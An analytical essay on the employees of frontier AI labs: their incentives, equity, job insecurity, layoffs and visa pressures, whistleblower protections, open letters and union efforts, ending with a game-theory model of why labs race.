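People who build AI despite thinking it could be catastrophic usually argue that somebody will build it regardless, so careful people should do it first. Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, months before they founded OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

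Bernard Williams described a very similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Someone who judges only by results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the importance of George making the weapons himself, against convictions he had built his life around.

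Even on results alone, the argument needs more than the claim that others will build AI. The careful developer must actually be safer, and its arrival mustn't make the others much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing developers would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10%. A careful newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first to build the dangerous system, and its own risk would be 6%:

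(1/3 × 6%) + (2/3 × 10%) ≈ 8.7%

The newcomer has made the world a little safer. But if its entry makes the others hurry, and their risk rises to 12%, the benefit disappears:

(1/3 × 6%) + (2/3 × 12%) = 10%

A careful developer can also help by publishing safety research or showing that customers will pay for caution, which would lower the risk at other companies too. Nobody can yet reliably measure any of these effects. But the argument can be repeated. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and some of their staff later left to start Anthropic, so the same worry produced two more competitors.

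An individual employee can argue that refusing a job at a lab would hardly slow the lab down, because it could easily hire somebody just as good. This argument is weakest for the best-paid researchers, since companies don't offer $300 million to people they can easily replace. Those researchers can still argue that they would use their position more carefully than whoever took it instead.

Hinton sounded doubtful about the argument after leaving Google in 2023. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

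### Does belief follow interest?

Critics suspect that lab staff believe this argument because it lets them keep well-paid and fascinating jobs. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it needn't involve dishonesty.

Experiments show that people's interests can shape what they sincerely believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups read the same documents, so knowing their side apparently affected how people interpreted the evidence.

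In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found that people at international debating competitions became more confident that the facts supported their side after it was randomly assigned to them. An employee who often defends their company to friends and journalists might persuade themselves in the same way.

No published study appears to have tested whether equity changes how lab staff view AI's risks. Comparing their views with those of other researchers wouldn't show this, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to apply. Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same people about the risks before they joined and again after their equity had grown. They could also compare colleagues who did similar work but joined a few months apart, before and after a sharp rise in the share price. The companies have the records to do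 this, but they would also need staff to answer candidly.

Motivated reasoning can also affect people who think AI is dangerous. Altman, Amodei and many of their employees signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An employee who accepts that risk can still justify keeping the job by believing that their company is the most careful one. That belief is easier to check than a forecast about extinction, because outsiders can compare how companies test and release their models.

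## How secure are the jobs of the people who build AI?

Equity gives staff a reason to want their company to succeed, and fear of dismissal may discourage them from questioning how it does so. Some have much more to fear than others. A famous researcher who falls out with one lab can expect a rival to call within days. An ordinary engineer may need months to find a similar job, and a contractor who rates chatbot answers can suddenly lose all their work by email.

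### Dismissal and the law

Employment in most of the United States is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason. Montana is the main exception. Dismissing someone for certain reasons, including race and religion, is illegal in every state, and federal law protects employees who act together over their working conditions.

What counts as a working condition isn't always clear. Fortune (2024) reported that Google dismissed 28 employees in April 2024 after a protest against its contract with the Israeli government. Google said people had refused to leave the premises. Employees who protest about a customer probably have a weaker legal claim than those who protest about pay.

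Google DeepMind's staff in London have more protection. British employers need a fair reason to dismiss anyone who has worked for them for two years, and in January 2027 that period will drop to six months.

Top researchers depend less on legal protection because rival companies want to hire them. When Thinking Machines Lab parted with its technology chief, Barret Zoph, in January 2026, OpenAI announced his return the same day. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and at least $20 million in extra equity, not to join Ilya Sutskever's new company. According to data from the firm Zeki in Fortune (2026), 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

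Job prospects differed sharply among Google employees in the summer of 2026. The company laid off 52 employees in Washington state, including software engineers and recruiters, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Lays Off 52 Employees in Washington, Including Engineers, Managers, and Recruiters*. Around the same time, four of its best-known researchers, including Jeff Dean, left to start their own company, and Google invested in it.

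But being in demand doesn't protect a particular job. By March 2026, only two of xAI's 12 co-founders remained. Guodong Zhang, one of those who left, told colleagues he was leaving after Musk had blamed him for problems with a coding product and taken away his main duties, according to Newsmax's *Musk Ousts xAI Founders as AI Coding Effort Falters* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

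AI companies have repeatedly cut jobs while spending record sums on chips. The table's numbers for Scale AI, GlobalLogic and xAI come from Thubron's *Google lays off 200 AI contractors without warning amid worker disputes*. Those for Meta's AI unit come from reporter.gr's *Meta*, a Greek article based on CNBC's reporting. The final row comes from *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation.

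| Date | Company | Who lost their work | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Scale AI | About 200 employees and 500 contractors | The company said it had expanded too quickly |
| August 2025 | GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google | More than 200 raters | A "ramp-down" of the project |
| September 2025 | xAI | 500 annotators | A switch from general to specialist "AI tutors" |
| October 2025 | Meta's AI unit | 600 employees | Smaller teams would decide faster |
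| May 2026 | Meta | 10% of all employees | Internal documents describe a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work |

Long service did not protect employees at Meta. The October cut hit FAIR, its older research group, but spared the new team that Zuckerberg had recruited that summer. Laid-off employees lost access to internal systems but stayed on the payroll until 21 November. Meta also offered severance of 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each full year of service, minus the notice period, so someone with four years' service would have received about 24 weeks' pay in total.

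Google's raters had less protection. The Tech Portal's *More than 200 contract workers cut from Google’s AI development teams* (2025) reports that they had no paid leave and little job security. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, learned by email that he had lost his job, and said he didn't know what "ramp-down" meant. Google responded to complaints by saying that the raters worked for GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, not for Google.

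xAI has kept cutting. In February 2026 Musk told staff that some of them had been better suited to the company's early stage, according to RB.RU's *Илон Маск объявил о сокращении штата в ИИ-стартапе xAI*, a Russian article that cites The Wall Street Journal. He also praised Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, for producing about 50 million videos a day. In November SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who had worked on Imagine, most of the team, as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported. Even work on a product that the owner likes can be insecure.

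Heavy spending on AI doesn't guarantee work for the people who build it. In July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in the team behind its own AI models, though it planned to invest about $200 billion that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026).

### What makes it hard to leave

Unvested equity is the most valuable thing many employees would lose if they resigned or were dismissed. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years, and the share price triples in the first year. An engineer who leaves at the end of that year, by choice or not, loses $9 million in unvested stock. A rival may offer a large grant, but it does not need to replace the whole gain unless the engineer is exceptional. Equity therefore ties employees most strongly to the companies whose shares have risen most.

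Engineers on a work visa may have to leave the country if they lose their job. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that depends on a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, they usually have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, obtain another kind of visa or leave. They can start a new job as soon as the employer has filed a petition, but interviews alone can take weeks. Losing a job can also set back an application for permanent residence, which the employer normally sponsors too. Most AI researchers working in the United States took their first degree abroad, but the labs don't publish how many of their staff still need a visa.

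In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions, mainly for workers outside the country. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000, according to Pavithran in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. An employer that sponsored a dismissed engineer within 60 days would usually have avoided the charge, but sponsoring one who had to go home first could have cost it $100,000.

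In June 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee. An appeals court refused in July to reinstate it while the government appealed, because Congress had not clearly authorised such a fee, according to Mondaq's *Appeals Court Keeps $100,000 H-1B Fee Blocked* (2026). Trump extended the fee to September 2027 anyway, and a judge in California blocked it again. Officials have since begun approving some petitions without the fee, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*.

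Other changes could matter more to people already in the country. In August 2026 the administration proposed a fee of $103,265 that would also cover first-time applicants living in the United States, such as foreign graduates of American universities. A frontier lab that gives a new engineer $2 million a year in pay and stock could afford the fee, but a small company might not. Dismissed workers would then have fewer potential employers. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* reports that Trump also told officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of American workers when they assess its petitions. The visa lottery now favours higher wages, which should help most lab engineers.

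DeepMind also reportedly holds some AI researchers in Britain to non-compete clauses, which bar them from joining a rival for six to 12 months. Nolan writes that they receive their normal salary during this time but have no work to do. California doesn't enforce such clauses, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use them against staff in San Francisco. British courts will enforce one if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business.

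AI changes so fast that a researcher could return from a year's paid leave with outdated knowledge and no recent papers. The non-compete also makes a researcher less attractive to a rival that needs someone immediately. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found that after Hawaii banned these clauses for technology workers in 2015, job moves rose by about 11% and pay for new hires by about 4%. DeepMind's clauses haven't stopped everyone from leaving for rivals, though Zeki's figures don't separate researchers in London from those in California.

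### Automating their own work

Some of the people who build AI expect it to take their jobs. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025).

Employees reported using Claude in 59% of their work and said it made them 50% more productive, but more than half could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. In the interviews, many said it was hard to guess what their careers would look like in a few years. One described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job", and another was hopeful for now but expected to become irrelevant in the long term. Others looked forward to managing many copies of Claude. Some planned to specialise in reviewing its work, or to spend more time helping colleagues agree on what to build.

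Anthropic didn't report how many of the 53 interviewees were worried, and they may not have been typical. About half of the survey's participants answered a post in the company's chat channels. The researchers messaged another 207 people directly, and 64 replied. They then interviewed the first 53 who responded, so people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the employee's name, so the answers weren't anonymous. Staff had a reason to praise a product their employer sells, which makes the productivity figures less reliable but the complaints more believable.

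Company leaders have made stronger statements since then. Sam Altman said in January 2026 that OpenAI would hire much more slowly because AI let it do more with fewer people, but by March the company reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. Also in January, Zuckerberg told investors that one very talented person could now finish projects that used to need a big team.

At a retreat in Hawaii that month, Meta's executives acted on this belief by planning "Project OT", in which small groups of employees would oversee AI agents. Reuters found that the executives considered cutting many teams by up to 60%, with layoffs in May and November. Hours before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round.

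In *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, Stan (2026) writes that Zuckerberg reversed course because the AI agents hadn't delivered. Reuters also describes employees in "open revolt" and investors who doubted Meta's AI spending. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, writes that the plan left Meta with low morale and a "mercenary" culture. The May layoffs still went ahead the day after Zuckerberg changed his mind. Executives who overestimate AI can therefore threaten jobs before AI can do the work.

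Raters may be easier to replace. GlobalLogic appeared to be using them to train a system to rate answers automatically, according to internal documents described in *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, RecentlyHeard's copy of a Wired article.

Among engineers, the clearest change is in hiring. Juniors make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires than before, but the company has grown so fast that it still employs more of them. Their number appears to have risen from roughly 120 in early 2025 to about 400 in 2026, based on their share of technical staff and the company's headcount. Large technology companies cut back earlier, hiring less than half as many new graduates in 2024 as in 2019, according to SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks staff moves. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic explain part of that fall.

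### Why people automate their own jobs

Equity can make automation profitable for the people it replaces. Take an Anthropic employee with a salary of $500,000 and $17.5 million of vested shares, about the average for staff other than the founders. If AI took the job and the employee went five years without work, the lost salary would come to $2.5 million. A 15% rise in the share price would cover it:

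15% × $17.5 million ≈ $2.6 million

A recent recruit with $1 million of equity would need the share price to rise by 250%, and would lose any unvested shares along with the job. Raters generally own no shares in the company whose model they train, so they get nothing in return if their work is automated.

One person who refuses to help automate the work also achieves very little. Suppose 3,000 technical employees, contributing equally, could automate their own jobs in two years. If one refuses, the others finish about six hours later. The person who refused may look slow beside colleagues who use agents, and so be laid off first. Engineers could all prefer a slower pace and still each have a reason to automate as fast as they can.

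Many also expect AI to improve their jobs rather than eliminate them. Some of Anthropic's engineers compared Claude to earlier programming languages that freed programmers from managing memory by hand. On average, staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted tasks themselves. This hope is reasonable while engineers' judgement is still scarce, but it depends on AI not learning the higher-level work too.

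### Does insecurity keep people silent?

People who fear for their jobs might keep quiet about a dangerous model or a rushed test. Research on other workplaces gives this idea some support. Berntson, Näswall and Sverke (2010) surveyed more than 700 Swedish office workers and found that those who felt insecure spoke up less and were keener to leave. The survey can't show which came first, since people whose managers ignore them may also start to worry about their jobs.

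Johnson, Schwab and Koval provide stronger evidence in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*. They compared American states that adopted a legal exception to at-will employment at different times, and found that workplaces became safer afterwards. This finding may apply less to AI companies, because factory workers who report a broken machine are protecting themselves, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on strangers.

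A secure job doesn't remove every reason to stay silent. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% remembered a time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They mentioned fear of looking bad more often than fear of punishment. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who can easily leave may do so instead of trying to fix things. A lab's most employable researchers could therefore risk the least by criticizing it but also be the quickest to leave.

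There is little direct evidence from AI companies on whether job insecurity discourages staff from raising concerns. Some of Google's raters said short contracts and a lack of benefits made them reluctant to do so, and two complained to the federal labour board that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for speaking up. These are allegations from a small number of people, mostly about pay and conditions. No published study appears to compare how often staff with secure and insecure jobs at a frontier lab raise safety concerns.

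Job insecurity can also make people more outspoken. Meta's employees revolted when they came to believe the company wanted to replace them. According to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, from HR NEWS, Sofia Liguori, an engineer at DeepMind in London, first learned of Google's Israeli contract because Google had dismissed the people who protested against it. She later helped organise a demonstration outside her office. She resigned in October 2026, having decided that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

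## What can employees do when they object to a company's decision?

Sofia Liguori tried petitions and a demonstration before she resigned from DeepMind. Other employees have argued with their managers, written to the board, gone to a journalist or complained to a regulator. Arguing with a manager is usually the least risky of these. Employees who go public or resign can lose their jobs and a good deal of equity.

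### Arguing and reporting inside the company

Most disagreements stay private, so outsiders mainly learn about the ones that ended badly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

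The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely in March after staff and investors objected, according to the Financial Times. The executive, who had already lost her job, may have influenced that decision, but the investors' objections could explain it just as well.

Employees can also take their objections directly to the board. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. He sent it to some board members after a security incident, and says the company reprimanded him for it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his firing.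 OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it.

An anonymous channel is safer because managers don't know whom to punish. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, has required large developers to run one since January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the company must update the person who reported a concern every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to send these summaries to an officer or director accused in the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

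These summaries could help directors who otherwise depend on the chief executive's staff for information. But anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If only six people have seen a test result, a detailed report about it will point to one of them.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. None of the seven appears to publish how many reports it receives.

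### Open letters

Employees can sign a joint letter, which spreads the risk among them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed one against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in February 2025. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, around 5% of the lab, signed a letter against military contracts. Three months later, TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response.

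The largest employee letter about AI safety, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" it.

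The letter's signatories didn't ask any company to change its plans. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore sign with little fear of annoying their bosses.

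Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the letter's modest request was a strength because people could support it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to slow down now. The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

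Congress has not passed a law that would do what they asked. In September, senators from both parties discussed making developers show that they were taking reasonable precautions and letting government auditors test their models. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

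In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. These rules would let the government watch automated research more closely but wouldn't give it a way to slow that research down.

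### Union organising at DeepMind

Employees can join a union, which can keep up pressure longer than a letter can. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google working with the Israeli military and dropping its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

British law limits what a union could do about either. If a union wins recognition through the legal procedure, the employer has to bargain with it over pay, hours and holidays, but not over the company's choice of customers. A lawful strike must be mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions or dismissals. Staff who went on strike mainly to end a military contract, as Liguori thought they should have done, might have no legal protection if Google dismissed them. They would have a stronger legal position if they demanded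 the right to refuse military work themselves, since that concerns their own duties.

### Going to the press or a regulator

The best-documented case of going to the press concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been making departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise it. They had 60 days to sign a release and promise never to disparage OpenAI, or they could lose equity that had already vested. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the promise covered even criticism based on publicly known facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

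Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to cancel vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns and to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked the companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

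OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said it wouldn't enforce them. It later promised in its safety framework (its written rules on dangerous capabilities) not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. No developer appears to have promised to protect staff who disclose confidential information to the public as a last resort.

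That same month, The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC. They said the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting wrongdoing. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make them. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action. The whistleblowers also wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who the following year introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

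### Resigning over safety

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to the team's work. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that much.

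Altman responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company broke up Leike's team, but eleven days after his public criticism it announced the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that oversees safety and can now halt a release. Leike's resignation was probably only part of the reason OpenAI created the committee, since the company was also dealing with the exit agreements and Ilya Sutskever's departure that month.

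Other researchers have given more general reasons for leaving. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely, and said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that the world was "in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Neither was mainly protesting a single decision, so their employers had no specific demand to meet.

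Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. Reuters reported that one of his reasons was that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Days after he left, Amodei and other executives publicly called for a slower pace. Coxon's resignation can hardly have changed Amodei's mind, since Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, but it added to public alarm while senators were discussing new rules.

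### When a danger breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Coxon, for example, didn't accuse Anthropic of a crime.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an imaginary company. The company finds in testing that users could get its new model to carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. It adds safeguards that its staff consider weak, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. The company then fires an employee who confidentially reported this to a government agency. It isn't clear that the company broke any law, so the employee may have no legal claim.

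Federal employees are protected if they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, as are some private-sector employees in New York, but most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors. Anthropic's shares are now listed, so its staff can use that law if, for instance, they report that the company has misled investors about a safety test.

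SB 53 covers some dangers that don't involve breaking a law, but only very large ones. *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The damage from the imaginary model would fall well below $1 billion, although an attack on a hospital or power grid might injure enough people to meet the threshold. Grassley's bill has no such threshold, so it would probably protect the employee.

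The table compares SB 53 with European Union law and Grassley's proposal. It draws on FindLaw's copy of the statute and the text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who qualifies | Employees with contracts under California law | Employees, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
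| Legal but dangerous conduct | Only "catastrophic" risks, and only for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No, but ignoring a serious risk may breach the EU's AI Act | Failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | The employer, public authorities and, as a last resort, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people inside the company |
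| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Not passed |

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many of the people who might notice a problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition of staff who manage risk unclear, so an engineer who comes across a dangerous result by chance may not qualify, though any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protections, so raters and other data workers who aren't employees aren't covered.

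The federal bill covers contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. If Google asked an intermediary to drop a rater who had complained, the rater might have a claim against the intermediary but not against Google.

Grassley's bill would make retaliation easier to prove. It uses the burden of proof from an aviation safety law. Employees would have to show that their report contributed to their dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Under such a rule, if the executive dismissed in January had shown that a protected report contributed, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence for its account of the dismissal.

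An employee who won would get their job back and twice their lost pay, plus damages. Someone on $500,000 a year who won after two years would receive $2 million in back pay. But the bill doesn't mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether to compensate them for unvested shares, which could be worth far more.

The bill also offers no reward for reporting, as The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes. The SEC does pay rewards, which Bullock and Arnold put at more than $2.2 billion for 444 people since 2012, or about $5 million each. Rewards seem to encourage employees to report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government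 recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

Staff outside the EU may also report to its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and lets people answer follow-up questions without giving their names. But AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that protection from retaliation requires a contract under EU law. Anthropic's employees in Dublin would normally have one, while those in San Francisco would not. DeepMind's London staff rely on British law, which already protects workers who reasonably report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

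Neither American measure in the table gives staff a general right to go to the press. AIWI wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent, much as EU law does. Companies would object that staff could then reveal trade secrets to competitors, which is why Bullock and Arnold think the bill's narrower approach is sensible.

Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. But a July vote to begin debating that bill failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed, and debate still hadn't begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If neither measure passes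 before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

California's protections could also change. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the original FRONTIER Act would have moved regulation of frontier safety from the states to the federal government. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

### How much leverage staff have

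A company that offers a researcher $300 million has good reason to listen when that researcher objects. But leading researchers have often wanted different things, and one resignation rarely stops a project. Employees have far more power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they pressed the board into reinstating Altman.

Resigning also leaves fewer critics behind. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers oppose its plans. If half of them resign and the lab replaces them with supporters, opposition falls from 10% to 5%. The remaining critics may find it harder to speak up, and they have lost colleagues who could have confirmed what they saw.

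Employees who leave may have more influence elsewhere. Leike continued his research at Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee there. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo could criticise it openly, which his colleagues could not easily do while they worked there.

Staff pressure has changed some decisions. OpenAI's exit agreements are the best example, because the company reversed itself within days and the employees' demand was specific. Press coverage was essential, but it depended on former employees who were willing to talk or hand over documents. Google also gave way within months after large employee protests against Project Maven.

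Neither concession cost much at the time. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and the Maven contract reportedly began at about $9 million, although Google's executives expected it to grow. By contrast, Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, and Google has kept its part despite years of petitions, protests and resignations. There appears to be no public case in which staff pressure alone stopped the release of a frontier model. Stopping a release would usually cost a company far more than either concession did.

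## Why might competition push companies to take more risk than they want?

Holding back a model costs a company sales, but at least two leading executives say they would slow down if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh recount this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), one of several papers that formally model how companies can end up racing when none of them wants to.

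### Two labs and one prize

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. A lab's expected payoff is:

P(win) × 100 × (1 − p) − p × L

Here p is the chance of a disaster. A disaster destroys the prize, and each lab loses L, whichever lab caused it. If both labs make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has an 80% chance. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are fast.

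Suppose L is 100. A lab that is fast while its rival is careful gets 0.8 × 100 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = 62. The table gives one lab's payoff in each case.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab is careful | 47 | 8 |
| Lab is fast | 62 | 20 |

A lab gains by going fast whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore go fast and get 20 each, when they could have had 47 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful wouldn't help, because each lab would gain 15 by breaking its promise.

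Neither lab has misjudged the danger. A single owner of both labs would keep both careful even if L were zero, because a disaster would still destroy the prize. With L at zero, the owner's payoff would be 98 with two careful labs, 90 with one fast lab and 80 with two fast labs.

A larger loss changes the labs' choices. If L is above 287.5, each lab does best by being careful whatever its rival does. If L is between 220 and 287.5, each lab does best by going fast against a careful rival and being careful against a fast one. In that range, a lab would benefit from convincing its rival that it will go fast no matter what.

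### Who bears the cost of a disaster?

L covers only the lab's own loss. Suppose the public would also lose 2,000 in a disaster. When both labs switch from careful to fast, the public's expected loss rises by 0.18 × 2,000 = 360, more than three times the value of the whole prize. The labs' payoffs don't include this loss, which is why economists expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders.

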